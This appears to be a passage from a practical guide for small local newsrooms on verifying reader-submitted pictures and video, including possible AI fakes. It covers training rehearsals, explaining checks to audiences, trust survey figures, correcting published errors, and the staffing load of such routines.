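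The cheapest useful training is probably a rehearsal. One person brings a real picture and a fake from the previous month, and the others work through the routine before learning which is fake. The Mississippi researchers think role-playing could work as training because their participants found it engaging, though they didn't measure whether it improved accuracy. OpenAI's video for news organisations about its image checker, *Spot The Fake* (2026), could fill part of a session.

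### Telling the audience how the newsroom checked

Trusting News, a non-profit that trains journalists, advises newsrooms to say how they verified a picture, because anyone can write "verified" under it. The caption for the dam video could read: "A resident filmed this from the road bridge at 8:52 p.m. We spoke to her, compared the video with our own pictures of the dam, and had a reporter at the scene." This caption takes a minute to write from the log and lets readers judge the evidence for themselves. If the resident wants to stay anonymous, the editor should leave out the bridge and the exact time.

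The same approach works for debunking a fake. Reuters explained how its journalists compared a false picture of Renee Good, supposedly taken moments before her death, with verified pictures from the scene. Her position in the car, the facial expressions and the backgrounds didn't match.

Direct evidence that such explanations build trust is limited. According to Trusting News, a study by the Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas at Austin found that adding an "explain your process" box to a story could improve people's opinion of a news organisation. The box covers how journalists reported the story, which is broader than how they checked a picture.

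Trusting News has also worked with ten newsrooms to teach the public about AI, and points to KXAN, a television station in Austin, as an example. The published results combine the newsrooms, so they don't show how KXAN's viewers reacted. In a survey of 2,039 Americans, 48% said a single item made them trust the organisation behind it more, 43% said it made no difference and 7% trusted it less. An item on spotting AI content increased trust more often (49%) than one on what AI can and can't do (38%). Among people with little or no trust in news, 35% said their trust had increased.

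These results are people's own reports, given right after they saw one item, and the project tested lessons about AI, not notes on how a newsroom had verified a picture. The 275 people from the newsrooms' own audiences who answered a separate survey were less likely to report a gain, perhaps because most already trusted the newsroom. Still, the results suggest that publishing a short guide carries little risk for a station. KRGV's *How to spot AI generated images and online content*, published before the 2026 primary elections, gave viewers instructions for a reverse image search.

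Mentioning AI can also reduce readers' trust. WVXU (2026) reports that 94% of people in an earlier survey wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI, but when newsrooms did so, more than a third said they lost trust in the story. Those disclosures were about journalists using AI in their own work, and readers may react differently to a detector run on somebody else's video. An editor should still mention a detector if its result affected the decision, but should describe the phone calls and the site visit first.

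### Correcting a mistake

Deleting a post that shared a fake doesn't correct the error. The television host Chris Cuomo shared a deepfake of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that carried a prominent AI label. Pfefferkorn recounts in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* that Cuomo deleted the post but demanded that she disavow the words the fake attributed to her.

A local newsroom should correct a mistake everywhere it published the file, including social media and the next newscast. If the dam video had turned out to show a different dam, the newsroom could have written, "We published a video that shows another dam. We had not confirmed the location." The correction should link to the accurate story without replaying the false clip. The duty editor can publish a correction without waiting for a colleague, and should phone anyone the mistake has harmed.

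Some people who saw the mistake will never see the correction, and others will see it but still believe the mistake. Ten minutes of careful checking before publication therefore does more good than even the best-written correction.

### Can five people keep this up?

A common objection to verification routines is that small newsrooms are already too busy, and survey answers from journalists support it. Gómez-Calderón and López-Martín (2025) surveyed 195 Spanish press journalists in 2023. Of these, 77.9% said lack of time or too much work hindered verification, and 87.2% said they could check more thoroughly if they had fewer tasks. Three quarters had no specific training in verification, and only 1.5% regularly used InVID, a free video-checking tool. Fewer than one in ten regularly checked information together with colleagues. The sample wasn't representative, and fewer than a fifth of respondents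 worked for outlets with under ten employees, where the pressure may be worse.

But nearly 60% of the same journalists said they usually spent more than half an hour on verification, though their answers covered facts of every kind. An eight-minute check of a reader's picture is well within that. Holding back a doubtful file takes no time, but the newsroom may lose the story, or readers may go to Facebook for the video.

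The routine is most likely to fail on the busiest nights, when a storm brings in 60 pictures and the only editor is also updating the website. She can then check just the two or three she wants to lead with and leave the rest until morning. She should still insist on outside confirmation for a high-harm file, because that may take only one phone call.

Nobody seems to have followed a newsroom of this size for a year to see which steps its staff keep using, but an editor can find out from the log. If the detector hasn't changed a decision in six months, the newsroom can stop using it for routine files. The call to an outside source deserves a longer trial, since it may matter only once a year.
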